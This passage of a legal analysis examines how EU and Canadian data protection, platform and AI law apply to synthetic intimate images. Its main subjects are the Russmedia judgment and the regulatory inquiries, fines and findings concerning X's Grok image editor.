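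It is less certain that a social network must check posts in advance. The Court's answers refer throughout to "the operator of an online marketplace", and which measures are appropriate depends on the service. An advertiser can wait a few hours for approval, whereas people expect a post to appear at once. However, a large social network can hardly claim not to know that users post sexual fakes.

The operator of an anonymous image board where users request nudes of people they know has every reason to expect unlawful sexual images, and probably meets the test if it earns money from visitors. But if the board is run from abroad, collecting compensation could be as difficult as collecting the fines against Clearview. A small forum run by volunteers, without advertising or broad rights over posts, has a good argument that it is only a host. The judgment does little for girls whose pictures circulate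 in a WhatsApp group, as in Almendralejo, because it concerned data that any internet user could see.

A website that hosts an AI model trained on one woman's face is a harder case. The model may contain her personal data, but that data does not concern her sex life until someone uses the model to make a sexual picture. The duty to check for sensitive data may therefore not apply to the model, even where its purpose is obvious.

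A platform whose own chatbot makes the image may not count as a host. In May 2026, a Munich court held that the AI-written overviews in a search engine's results are the operator's own content, so the operator could not use the DSA's exemptions (LG München I, 2026). That case concerned false claims about companies, not the GDPR, but the same reasoning could apply to an image that a chatbot generates and posts.

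### The case against checking in advance

Two days after the judgment, Techdirt's *EU’s Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025) argued that the Court had made it effectively impossible to run any website with user-generated content in the EU. The objection has some force, because a website has to examine every post to find the ones that contain sensitive data, and it has to identify people who now post anonymously to know whether they are the person shown.

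Article 9 makes this worse because it also covers sensitive information that readers can infer. A photograph of two men at their wedding qualifies, and so does a message wishing a named friend a quick recovery from surgery. If the duty applied literally to every social network, the wedding guest and the well-wisher would both need proof of explicit consent before posting.

Even good software would make many mistakes at that scale. Suppose a network receives ten million pictures a day, including 1,000 synthetic intimate images. A filter that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly stops 1% of everything else would block 950 fakes and about 100,000 innocent pictures. Staff would have to review every blocked picture, or the innocent ones would stay blocked. Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* raises similar doubts about whether the duties are proportionate and feasible for small companies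 and platforms with many advertisements.

EU law also forbids imposing on hosts a general duty to monitor what they store. The Court said in a single sentence that compliance with the GDPR cannot be classified as general monitoring, and gave no reason. One possible reason is that the ban in the old directive was addressed to member states, whereas this duty comes from an EU regulation. That argument is weaker under Article 8 of the DSA, which bans any such general obligation without mentioning member states. The stronger argument is again that the DSA leaves data protection law unaffected.

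The Court also did not weigh freedom of expression. This mattered little for an advertisement that falsely offered a woman for sex, but it would matter more for social media, where people use pseudonyms to discuss their own sexuality or illness. A website that checks identities also has to protect its record of who posted what, which could leak.

Radlanski replies in *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* that the judgment introduces no fundamentally new principles. The CJEU had long defined controllers broadly and kept data protection separate from the hosting exemption. This answers the charge that the Court invented new law, but it does not make the duties any easier to carry out.

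A better reply is that the measures only have to be appropriate, so a court need not require the same checks for a wedding photograph as for a nude. Software can recognise nudity far more easily than every hint about someone's health, and large networks that ban nudity already screen for it. A network could hold back a realistic nude until the uploader shows that she is the person pictured or has that person's consent. This would catch many synthetic intimate images without making everyone else prove who they are.

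Even this narrower rule has drawbacks. Adults who lawfully post nude pictures of themselves would lose their anonymity towards the website, and a cautious operator might ban all nudity. The rule would also not cover fakes that show people in bikinis or transparent clothes, which users often request. Still, the operator would know who had posted a picture, which would help in cases like the several in which the Spanish authority could not identify the poster.

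### How courts treated the judgment in 2026

By the end of December 2025, large platforms were trying to work out what the ruling meant for them, according to Brandstätter (2025). The CJEU later narrowed the hosting exemption itself in two further judgments, which *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) discusses alongside *Russmedia*.

The first, in June 2026, concerned Coyote, an app that warns French drivers about police checks, and pornographic websites that did too little to keep children out. The Court held that a service can lose the exemption if it uses algorithms to determine which user information to broadcast, because this can give it control over that information. In July the Court held that Google could not use the exemption for YouTube channels whose content it examines before sharing revenue with them.

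These two rulings could help a depicted person where *Russmedia* does not. *Russmedia* left the exemption available against claims based on honour or image rights, but a social network with a ranked feed may now lose it for those claims too. Baneke and colleagues also point out a tension with the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to actively reduce risks, while the exemption requires them to be neutral. Schmon (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, warns of collateral damage to freedom of expression. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Singular*, sees difficulties in applying the June ruling to open social networks.

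A Frankfurt court applied similar reasoning to Meta in a case about fake advertisements using the name of Finanzfluss, a German personal-finance brand. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* that the judges held that Meta's advertising auction and its ranking of the feed amounted to control over content, so Meta lost the exemption. The possible fine of up to 250,000 euros for each further advertisement gives Meta a much stronger reason to look for copies than an award of 7,000 euros would.

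Data protection authorities have offered less guidance. Malta's authority, the IDPC, republished the Court's summary. Privacy authorities signed a joint statement on AI images two months after *Russmedia*, but it does not help a social network work out whether it must check posts in advance. To give hosts the exemption in data protection cases, EU legislators would probably have to amend the GDPR or the DSA, since both the old directive and the DSA leave data protection law unaffected.

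The most important test is a German case that began before *Russmedia* was decided. Renate Künast, a Green politician, sued Facebook in April 2021 over a meme that combined her picture with a quotation she had never said. The quotation had circulated for at least six years. Meta removed the posts she reported but refused to prevent similar ones. According to HateAid (2025), which supports her lawsuit, a Frankfurt court ruled in 2022 that Meta had to act against copies of the meme on its own initiative, as well as delete the one she reported.

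Germany's Federal Court of Justice paused Künast's case against Meta in February 2025 to wait for the *Russmedia* judgment, as Etteldorf explains. The judgment evidently did not settle the matter, because the German court referred its own questions to the CJEU on 27 October 2026. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that Künast wants damages and an order that Meta actively delete posts with the same meaning, including those nobody has reported. She told the court that a private individual cannot hire 30 people to search for such posts worldwide.

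Her demand is easier to meet than a duty to check everything in advance, because Meta would already know what to look for. It would also help many people depicted in synthetic intimate images, who now have to report each new copy themselves. Software can use a digital fingerprint of the original picture to find identical copies, and often cropped ones. A new fake of the same woman would have a different fingerprint, so a social network could find it only by recognising her face, which would probably mean processing her biometric data.

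The CJEU took 28 months to answer the Romanian court. At the same pace, its answer in the Künast case would come in early 2029.

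## Grok in Europe: the privacy inquiries and the ban that followed

X is a far easier target for regulators than ClothOff because it has an Irish company, lawyers and advertisers, and its chatbot Grok posted the images publicly under its own account name. Yet nearly a year after Grok began producing huge numbers of sexualised images of real people, no European data protection authority is known to have ruled on whether X broke the GDPR. The EU took less time than that to write, adopt and begin applying a new ban on tools that make such images.

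### What X released in 2025

Grok has been part of X since December 2024. In early 2025, X began letting users prompt Grok by tagging its account in a reply. By May, the technology site 404 Media was reporting that people used this feature to ask Grok to undress women in photographs, and that it often produced images of them in underwear or a bikini. In August, xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and short videos and had a "spicy" mode for sexual content. It generated a topless video of Taylor Swift for a journalist at The Verge who had not asked for nudity.

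The scandal followed a further release in late December 2025, a button on X that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok. Neither the person who had posted a picture nor anyone shown in it had to agree. Use rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

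### How many of the images were sexual

Journalists at Reuters, Bloomberg and The New York Times each tried to measure the problem. So did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits platforms. Fontana and colleagues followed with their academic study of posts from later in the winter.

| Source | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
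| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January 2026 | Counted public requests to put people in bikinis | 102 requests; Grok fully complied with at least 21 |
| Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Reported a researcher's count of images from the Grok account | About 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | Classified 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
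| The New York Times | Nine days to 8 January | Estimated a share of 4.4 million images | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Classified 20,000 images sampled from 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Sampled public conversations; software first, then human checks | About 3% of the conversations in which Grok made an image |

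The January totals are closer than they look. Averaged over the period, The New York Times's figure is about 8,300 images an hour and the CCDH's is about 11,400, compared with Bloomberg's 6,700. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The CCDH counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, while The New York Times counted only women and aimed for a cautious estimate.

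None of these totals measures how many people had their picture altered without consent. The CCDH classified finished images without looking at the requests that produced them, so its 3 million may include pictures that were already sexual before editing and pictures that users made of themselves.

The estimate of 23,000 images of children is based on 101 images in the CCDH's sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. The CCDH described them as sexualised images that appeared to show children, and some of those would not meet the criminal definition. On 15 January, 29% of the 101 images in the sample were still publicly accessible on X.

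The 3% from February and March is much lower than the January estimates, but it also measures something much narrower, covering only cases where a user had asked Grok to sexualise a real person. Human checks also removed more than 1,100 of the 2,643 conversations that the researchers' software had flagged. The January estimates relied heavily on software, so they could be too high because of similar errors, although software can recognise a bikini more easily than it can judge what a user wanted. The 3% may itself be too low, because images from 1,436 conversations were no longer available and the worst ones were presumably the most likely to disappear.

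### The restrictions of January 2026

On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the public Grok account, which meant it had payment details for the people making those requests. Non-subscribers could still use Grok's separate app. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz, who audited 43 incidents and argued that the paywall made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

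Five days later X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. The restriction applied to all users, including subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal.

These measures did not end the problem. Reuters reporters tested Grok again, using photographs of themselves and colleagues and telling it that the people shown had not agreed. It produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts. Fontana and colleagues began collecting posts more than a month after X's announcement and found new cases throughout the 37 days of collection.

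### Italy, the United Kingdom and Ireland

Italy's Garante published its December warning to users of image generators on 8 January. A warning, the mildest of the GDPR's corrective powers, tells people that what they intend to do would probably be unlawful. The Garante did not address this warning to X, but said it was working with the Irish authority on X and might take further steps. Although it had been able to act against ClothOff directly, it ordinarily has to wait for the Irish authority to act against X.

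The UK's Information Commissioner has no such constraint, because Brexit took the UK out of the lead-authority system. On 3 February 2026 the Commissioner opened formal investigations into whether X's Irish company and xAI used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful sexual images. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commissioner appears not to have issued a decision by early December.

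Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is X's lead privacy regulator for the whole EU because X's European company is in Dublin. The DPC announced its inquiry on 17 February, a day after notifying the company (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The inquiry covers both creating intimate or sexualised images with Grok and publishing them on X, where the images involve the data of people in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, including children. The DPC had been in contact with X since the first press reports several weeks earlier.

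Unlike the UK investigation, the Irish one names only X Internet Unlimited Company, not xAI. X could argue in its defence that xAI runs the model and users choose the edits. But X put the tool on its own platform and published the resulting images, and after *Russmedia* it would struggle to deny being at least a joint controller.

### What the four articles demand of an image generator

The DPC listed Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 of the GDPR as among those it would examine.

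Two of the basic principles in Article 5 are particularly difficult for X. Processing must be fair, and a woman who posts a holiday photograph would not reasonably expect the platform to reply with a generated image of her undressed. Data collected for one purpose must not be used for an incompatible one, and X held her photograph in order to show it to people. Article 5(2) also requires X, as the controller, to be able to demonstrate that it complied with the principles.

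X needs its own lawful basis under Article 6 for processing the picture. It will probably rely on legitimate interests and argue that most edits are harmless, such as a new background or better lighting. That argument may well work for an editor that reliably refuses to sexualise people. The DPC then has to decide whether to judge the feature as a whole or each kind of edit separately. If it judges them separately, the sexual edits have no realistic lawful basis.

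Article 25 requires the controller to build in suitable safeguards when it plans the processing and keep them in place while the service runs, taking account of the risks, the cost and what is technically possible. For an image generator, this would mean refusing, from launch, to sexualise recognisable people. Article 25(2) also prohibits default settings that expose someone's data to an indefinite number of people without that person's intervention. This could be the simplest breach to prove, because Grok posted its edits in a public thread by default and the person shown had no say in it.

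Article 35 requires a written assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, especially if it uses new technology. X would have had to describe the editing feature, explain why it was necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to the people in the pictures and say how it would reduce them. If a high risk remained, Article 36 required X to consult the DPC before the launch. If X had no adequate assessment in December 2025, it can't easily say that nobody foresaw the abuse, because the press had described it that May.

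The DPC's list does not mention Article 9. The word "including" means the DPC could still add it, but if it doesn't, the largest case of this kind could end without settling whether a fake nude is data about someone's sex life.

Six days after the Irish announcement, 61 privacy authorities issued their joint statement. According to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, an enforcement working group of the authorities' international network, the Global Privacy Assembly, coordinated the statement, and EDPB chair Anu Talus signed it for the Board. It sets out four principles for companies: robust safeguards, meaningful transparency, effective ways for people to protect themselves, and attention to the particular risks to children. The signatories' concern about image generators built into "widely accessible social media platforms" plainly applies to Grok. They promised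 to share information about their approaches, but the statement does not bind companies or set a deadline. Canada's privacy commissioner is the signatory that has since published findings about Grok.

### Why Dublin takes so long

In an Irish inquiry, the DPC first sends the company questions, and the answers usually lead to more. The DPC then sets out its provisional view, and the company can comment on the facts, the law and any proposed fine. The DPC sends a draft decision to the other authorities only after that.

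The GDPR sets time limits only for the steps after the draft decision. After the four weeks for objections, the other authorities have two weeks to react to a revised draft. If they still disagree, the European Data Protection Board normally has one month, or two in a complex case, and the DPC then has a month to adopt the final decision. These limits add up to about five months. The stage before the draft has no deadline because this inquiry began too early for the EU's new 15-month limit to apply.

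The DPC's case on TikTok's transfers of Europeans' data to China gives an idea of how long a case can take. It opened in September 2021 and led to a decision and a fine of 530 million euros in the spring of 2025. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering its order to stop the transfers.

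Some of this delay protects the person depicted as well as the company. Other authorities can object to a draft decision that is too lenient, and a court might overturn a decision that ignored X's right to reply. But even a careful ruling in 2029 would do little for someone whose picture spread in January 2026.

Article 66 does allow quicker action. Any authority concerned can impose temporary measures on its own territory for up to three months if it sees an urgent need to protect people. It can then ask the Board for an urgent decision covering all of Europe. Norway used this power in 2023 to ban Meta's targeted advertising for three months, and in October the Board extended the ban across the European Economic Area. Italy or Spain could have tried the same against Grok in the first week of January.

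The DPC itself can also ask the Irish High Court to suspend processing while an inquiry continues. It first did so in August 2024, when X was training Grok on Europeans' public posts. Within days X agreed to stop, and the case ended a month later when X made that commitment permanent.

No authority appears to have used either power in response to the sexual images. X's announcement of 14 January probably made action seem less urgent, and a court might have asked what was left to suspend. By late March, however, there was public evidence on X that the images had not stopped.

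### The pause of November 2026

The DPC did get quick results from X on a separate matter. X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had been gathering information about people other than its users, and X had used that information to train its models. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, says the DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice.

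This was part of a wider effort. An AI agent connected to someone's email or messages can also read what other people wrote to that person. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies, which it does not name, had planned to train models on such material and have now committed not to. The DPC had told them that the practice does not comply with the GDPR, and the whole process took a matter of weeks. The DPC threatens further action where necessary.

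The DPC asked each company to take one specific step that the company could take immediately, and stated its legal view in advance. It issued no formal order, and its lengthy procedure did not apply. A company with other sources of training data also loses little by giving one up, and it can pause voluntarily without admitting fault.

To some extent the DPC handled the images in the same way, since it was talking to X throughout the weeks in which X introduced its restrictions. Press coverage and threats from several governments make it impossible to say why X acted. But a voluntary measure is hard for outsiders to check. X said in January that it had fixed the problem, and researchers were still finding new images in March. A pause also does nothing for someone whose picture is already online, whereas a formal decision could order erasure and would help her in a claim for compensation.

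### The Digital Services Act case

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, opened its formal case over Grok on 26 January 2026. The DSA requires these platforms to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Platforms must carry out these assessments at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

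Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. She concludes from Grok's legal and technical structure that it is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have included it in either case, though X might answer that the chatbot is a separate service. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

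On this evidence the DSA case looks simpler than the Irish one. The Commission doesn't have to examine any individual's data or wait for other countries' authorities. It can also order interim measures if users face serious harm. Yet it had not decided the case by 3 December 2026. Its previous case against X took almost two years to produce a first fine, which was 120 million euros for matters such as misleading blue ticks. Vergnolle adds that the US administration is pressing the EU to go easier on American platforms.

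| Authority | Law | What it did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garante, Italy | GDPR | Warned users of image generators, December 2025 | Warning stands; Ireland leads on X |
| European Commission | DSA | Opened a case against X, January 2026 | Undecided |
| Information Commissioner, UK | UK GDPR | Opened investigations into X and xAI, February 2026 | No known decision |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | GDPR | Opened an inquiry into X, February 2026 | No known decision |

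In the meantime, European courts have made orders against xAI in civil cases, and people in the United States have sued it.

### What the new EU ban covers

The ban on nudification tools was a late addition to a package meant to simplify the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban and that the Council, which represents the member states, introduced it in March 2026. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the push for it in Parliament, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

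The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two points to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular generation or manipulation. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material.

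A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, breaks the rule if the system, like ClothOff, is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Grok in early January would have fitted this second description well, at least for the images that showed nudity. The preamble gives examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse.

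The rule for deployers, who use somebody else's system, is narrower and covers only those who use the system to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. A schoolboy who uses an app to make a nude image of a classmate is therefore outside the ban, and he may also be outside the GDPR if he keeps the picture to himself.

The definition of intimate parts matters even more for Grok. The preamble lists the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. It expressly leaves out realistic pictures of partial nudity that reveal none of these. The ban therefore does not cover a picture in which Grok puts a woman in an ordinary bikini, unless the picture also shows sexually explicit activity. Bikinis were the most visible user request in January. In Fontana and colleagues' later sample, 54% of the abusive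 requests were for a sexualised outfit and 15% for changes to a garment's material or transparency. See-through clothes could count as exposure, but the text does not settle it. The GDPR has no such threshold, because a fake picture of a woman in a bikini is still her personal data.

The ban is clearer than the GDPR about images with an invented body. The test is whether the face, voice or body seems credible, not whether the setting is realistic or the body matches the person's own. An operator therefore gains little by arguing that the naked body is invented.

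### Penalties and enforcers

The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). If ClothOff's turnover were about the same as its reported budget of three million euros, and it counted as a small company, its maximum fine would be 210,000 euros. Under the GDPR, the same company could be fined up to 20 million euros. The new ban's maximum fine is therefore higher than the GDPR's for a company the size of X, but much lower for a typical nudification business.

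The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the ban against Grok. It alone supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, and systems built on a model that the provider or another company in its group made. It can demand documents, inspect premises in the EU and have a system withdrawn from the market. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. Anyone can send it a complaint, but the fines go into the EU budget. The ban creates no right to compensation and leaves existing national remedies unchanged.

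National authorities deal with most other tools. In Ireland, the authority is a new AI office. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), it is likely to take a leading role because Meta and Google have their European headquarters there. However, the AI Office in Brussels has exclusive responsibility for those companies' own chatbots and platforms, so the bottleneck in Dublin under the GDPR should not recur in the same form.

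For AI built into a very large platform, the preamble makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry". Officials may therefore have to start with the kind of report in which X did not mention Grok. They can use information obtained under one of the two laws in a case under the other only if the company agrees.

### Whether Europe needed a new rule

Vergnolle questions whether adding legal provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. She argues that X's safeguards were missing because of choices the company made, and that the DSA already required it to assess and reduce the danger. The GDPR supports her argument, since all four articles in the Irish inquiry have applied since 2018. If regulators are slow to enforce the DSA and the GDPR, they may be just as slow to enforce new provisions.

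Civil liberties groups object to the ban. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, accepts that the harm is severe but says the drafting was rushed and the concept of intimacy may be too broad. The groups fear that cautious companies will block lawful material, including consensual adult content, the work of sex workers and information about sexual health. They also think a provider should not be liable merely because someone has misused a general-purpose tool. Finally, they criticize legislators for passing the ban in a simplification package that weakened other protections, when Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for a yearly review of the prohibited practices.

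The paper's complaint about procedure is convincing, but its complaint about breadth is less so, because the final text exempts consensual and unrealistic images and requires only reasonable and adequate safeguards from providers of general-purpose tools. The paper also says that the ban focuses on identifiability and body parts when the real issue is consent. That is hard to reconcile with a prohibition that depends on explicit consent. If anything, the definition of intimacy is too narrow for the women in the Grok pictures.

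Supporters of a new rule can point to gaps in the older laws. The GDPR does not cover a developer who publishes a model and never handles anyone's photograph, but the ban can, because it applies to whoever puts the system on the market. An authority can also test the tool and act on the result, without having to find a depicted person or argue about whether a foreign website offers its services to her. Member states also saw a need. In comments recorded in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland backed a new prohibition in the same month that its data protection authority opened the Grok inquiry, though it asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

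Both sides are partly right, because they have different targets in mind. Europe could already act against X under existing law, since X had clear duties and an address in Dublin, but it needed a new law for developers who release models that other people use for abuse. Some details of the ban are still open, and the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

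The ban has so far changed little for operators in hiding. Research for Green members of the European Parliament, reported by NewsIreland.EU, found nine of the ten leading nudification websites still online on the afternoon of 2 December, the day the ban took effect. The one website that appeared to have gone was governed by Estonian law, so its operator was presumably within easy reach of an EU authority. The ten websites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. A single day is too short to test any law, and the Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of these tools.

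## Grok in Canada: the privacy commissioner's findings

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, finished an investigation of Grok in less than five months. On 11 June 2026 he found that X Corp., which runs X, and xAI, which develops Grok, had broken the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector. He told them to suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that its safeguards worked. They refused, and he has no power to force them to comply.

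The commissioner's reasoning is in PIPEDA Findings 2026-004, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). Much of it could persuade a European regulator too, although the part about consent fits the GDPR less well.

### Jurisdiction over two American companies

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026), on 15 January Dufresne expanded an existing investigation of X Corp. and opened a related one into xAI. He did so without waiting for a depicted person to complain.

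PIPEDA covers organisations that handle personal information in the course of commercial activities. It applies to a foreign company if the company has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. X Corp. had about 8.8 million daily users there from whom it could earn money, and xAI had about 1.3 million. Both companies sell subscriptions in Canada, and their terms and privacy policies apply to Canadian users. Neither needed an office in Canada for PIPEDA to apply. Dufresne relied on an earlier Federal Court case against Globe24h, a Romanian website that republished Canadian court decisions.

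The commissioner also noted that the companies can collect information about Canadians who use neither service. A depicted person is often not a customer, so a company could argue that she falls outside the GDPR's rule for foreign companies. That argument does not apply under the Canadian test, which looks at the company's overall connection to the country. In Europe, the argument is irrelevant for X because it has an Irish company, but xAI could still raise it.

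### A false picture is still personal information

PIPEDA defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". Dufresne accepted that the body in a generated picture may not be the depicted person's own, but held that the picture is still her personal information, even if inaccurate, because it appears to be about her. The CJEU would very probably agree, given its broad reading of personal data in *Nowak*.

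### Why the companies needed express consent

Under PIPEDA, a company normally needs people's knowledge and consent before it handles their information, though it can sometimes infer consent from the circumstances. The commissioner's guidelines generally require express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm. Dufresne found that all three conditions applied.

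People who post a holiday photograph do not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual image, and the person in the photograph may not be the one who posted it. Possible harms include damage to reputation and mental health, lost job opportunities and sexual extortion.

The commissioner's reasons for finding the images sensitive are less consistent. He wrote that they disclose "physical and behavioural characteristics that are deeply personal", but he had recognised a few paragraphs earlier that an invented body discloses nothing about the real one. He also wrote that the images present people in sexually explicit situations. That description fits a fake nude better than a fake bikini picture, yet some of the estimates he cites count people in minimal clothing. These problems don't change the result, because the other two grounds would have been enough.

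The finding on sensitivity is only of limited help with Article 9 of the GDPR. In Canada, sensitivity depends on context and affects what kind of consent a company needs, whereas Article 9 applies only to a fixed list of categories.

A bigger difference is that consent is the main rule in PIPEDA but only one of six lawful grounds under the GDPR. Once the companies admitted that they did not ask for consent, Dufresne needed little more to find a breach. To find one under the GDPR, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) would also have to reject X's likely claim to a legitimate interest in offering the editor. Dufresne's findings on expectations and harm would help the DPC reject it, because an authority considers both when it weighs a company's interests against those of the people affected.

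### "Users bear primary responsibility"

X Corp. and xAI told Dufresne that they had no process for obtaining consent from depicted people and did not need one, because "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. X Corp. said any handling of personal information was "initiated and determined by the user". xAI likewise argued that the person who types the request is the one who collects, uses or discloses the information. Both added that users act for personal and artistic purposes, to which PIPEDA does not apply.

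According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Dufresne based his answer partly on the companies' privacy policies. Under its policy, xAI may collect the text and pictures users enter, including information about other people, and Grok's output. X Corp. collects posts and users' interactions with them under its policy. The companies also built the tool, host it and offer it commercially. The user's private or artistic purpose therefore does not excuse them.

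The privacy policies are the weaker part of this answer. They show that the companies received the pictures, but the companies had not denied that users chose what to do with them. The stronger point against the companies is that their own system made each image. A firm that sells ordinary photo-editing software for home computers could blame its users much more justifiably, because it never receives the photograph.

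X will probably use the same defence in Dublin. Its wording would fit the law better there, because "determined by the user" comes close to claiming that the user is the only controller. That claim will be hard to sustain after *Russmedia*, especially since Grok itself generated the images. The household exemption wouldn't help X either.

The Canadian case reveals a possible difficulty for the DPC. X Corp. provides the chatbot built into X, but xAI runs the separate app and the public Grok account that replies to posts. xAI said the public account is "in many ways" like any other user account on X. X's Irish company could therefore argue that xAI, which is not part of the Irish inquiry, published the images and X only hosted them. Dufresne avoided this problem by investigating both companies, and he reached the same findings against each.

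### The test of an appropriate purpose

In addition to its rule on consent, PIPEDA limits companies to purposes that "a reasonable person would consider are appropriate in the circumstances". Dufresne used four factors from *Turner v. Telus*, a Federal Court case about a telephone company that recorded its employees' voiceprints: how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a genuine business need, whether it could achieve the same thing with less intrusion at comparable cost and benefit, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits.

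He had already found the information sensitive. He accepted that both companies had a genuine interest in offering an image generator, but not in offering one that lets users make sexual images of real people without their consent. He thought the companies could probably have prevented those images while keeping the editor useful by building in strong safeguards before launch. He also found that the harm to the people depicted clearly outweighed any benefit to the companies.

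The analysis depends largely on how one describes the purpose. X Corp. and xAI said they had never intended to produce sexual images of real people, and nothing in the findings contradicts that. Dufresne instead asked about a service that is "capable of" producing them. Almost any image generator can do so to some extent, so if capability alone made a service unlawful, nearly all of them would be unlawful in Canada.

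In practice, the outcome depended on the quality of the safeguards. Dufresne accepted that checking the consent of everyone in every picture may be impractical on a general-purpose service. But the companies had chosen to release the tool in that form, so they could not rely on that difficulty. Since they couldn't check consent, they had to stop Grok from making the images.

This is sensible, but X Corp. or xAI could challenge it in court. PIPEDA does not explicitly require companies to build privacy into a product's design, and Dufresne has asked Parliament to add that requirement. The companies could argue that he has read it into a general clause about purposes. He could reply that a reasonable person would consider how a tool works in practice, not just what its maker hoped for.

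The DPC does not have this problem, because Article 25 of the GDPR expressly requires data protection by design. The Canadian findings on safeguards would therefore be easy to apply under the GDPR, and would have a firmer legal basis than they have in Canada. The DPC could also draw on them to decide whether to judge X's editing feature as a whole or each kind of edit separately. It could accept that the editor serves a legitimate interest but hold that this interest does not extend to a version without effective safeguards.

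### What the impact assessments missed

X Corp. had carried out a privacy impact assessment for Aurora, the image model that Grok began using in December 2024. The assessment was similar to the one that Article 35 of the GDPR requires. In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. This was useful for ordinary editing, but it also increased the risk of abusive intimate images of real people. X Corp. did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026.

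The updated assessment claimed that the events of late December showed "the effectiveness of this incident response protocol". It did not explain what the protocol involved, and Dufresne disagreed that it had been effective.

xAI assessed Grok in general but not the public account on X. It argued that the account merely gave people another way to use existing functions. Dufresne replied that the public account posts its pictures where anyone with access to the thread can see them, while the other versions share a picture only if the user passes on a link. The risk to the depicted person is plainly different, even if the software is the same.

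xAI had foreseen that someone might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. To reduce the risk, it limited how many requests people could make without logging in, so that abusers would need an account that xAI could ban. This assumes a few bad actors. The company did not consider that large numbers of users might do it, and it rated the occasional production of such images as a "low" risk.

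PIPEDA does not require an assessment, so in Canada these failures served mainly as evidence that the companies had not taken enough care. Under the GDPR the failures could themselves be breaches, because an assessment finished in March 2026 came too late for a model launched in July 2025. X's Irish company may have prepared separate assessments for Europe, and the DPC can demand to see them.

### Safeguards and the eleven-day response

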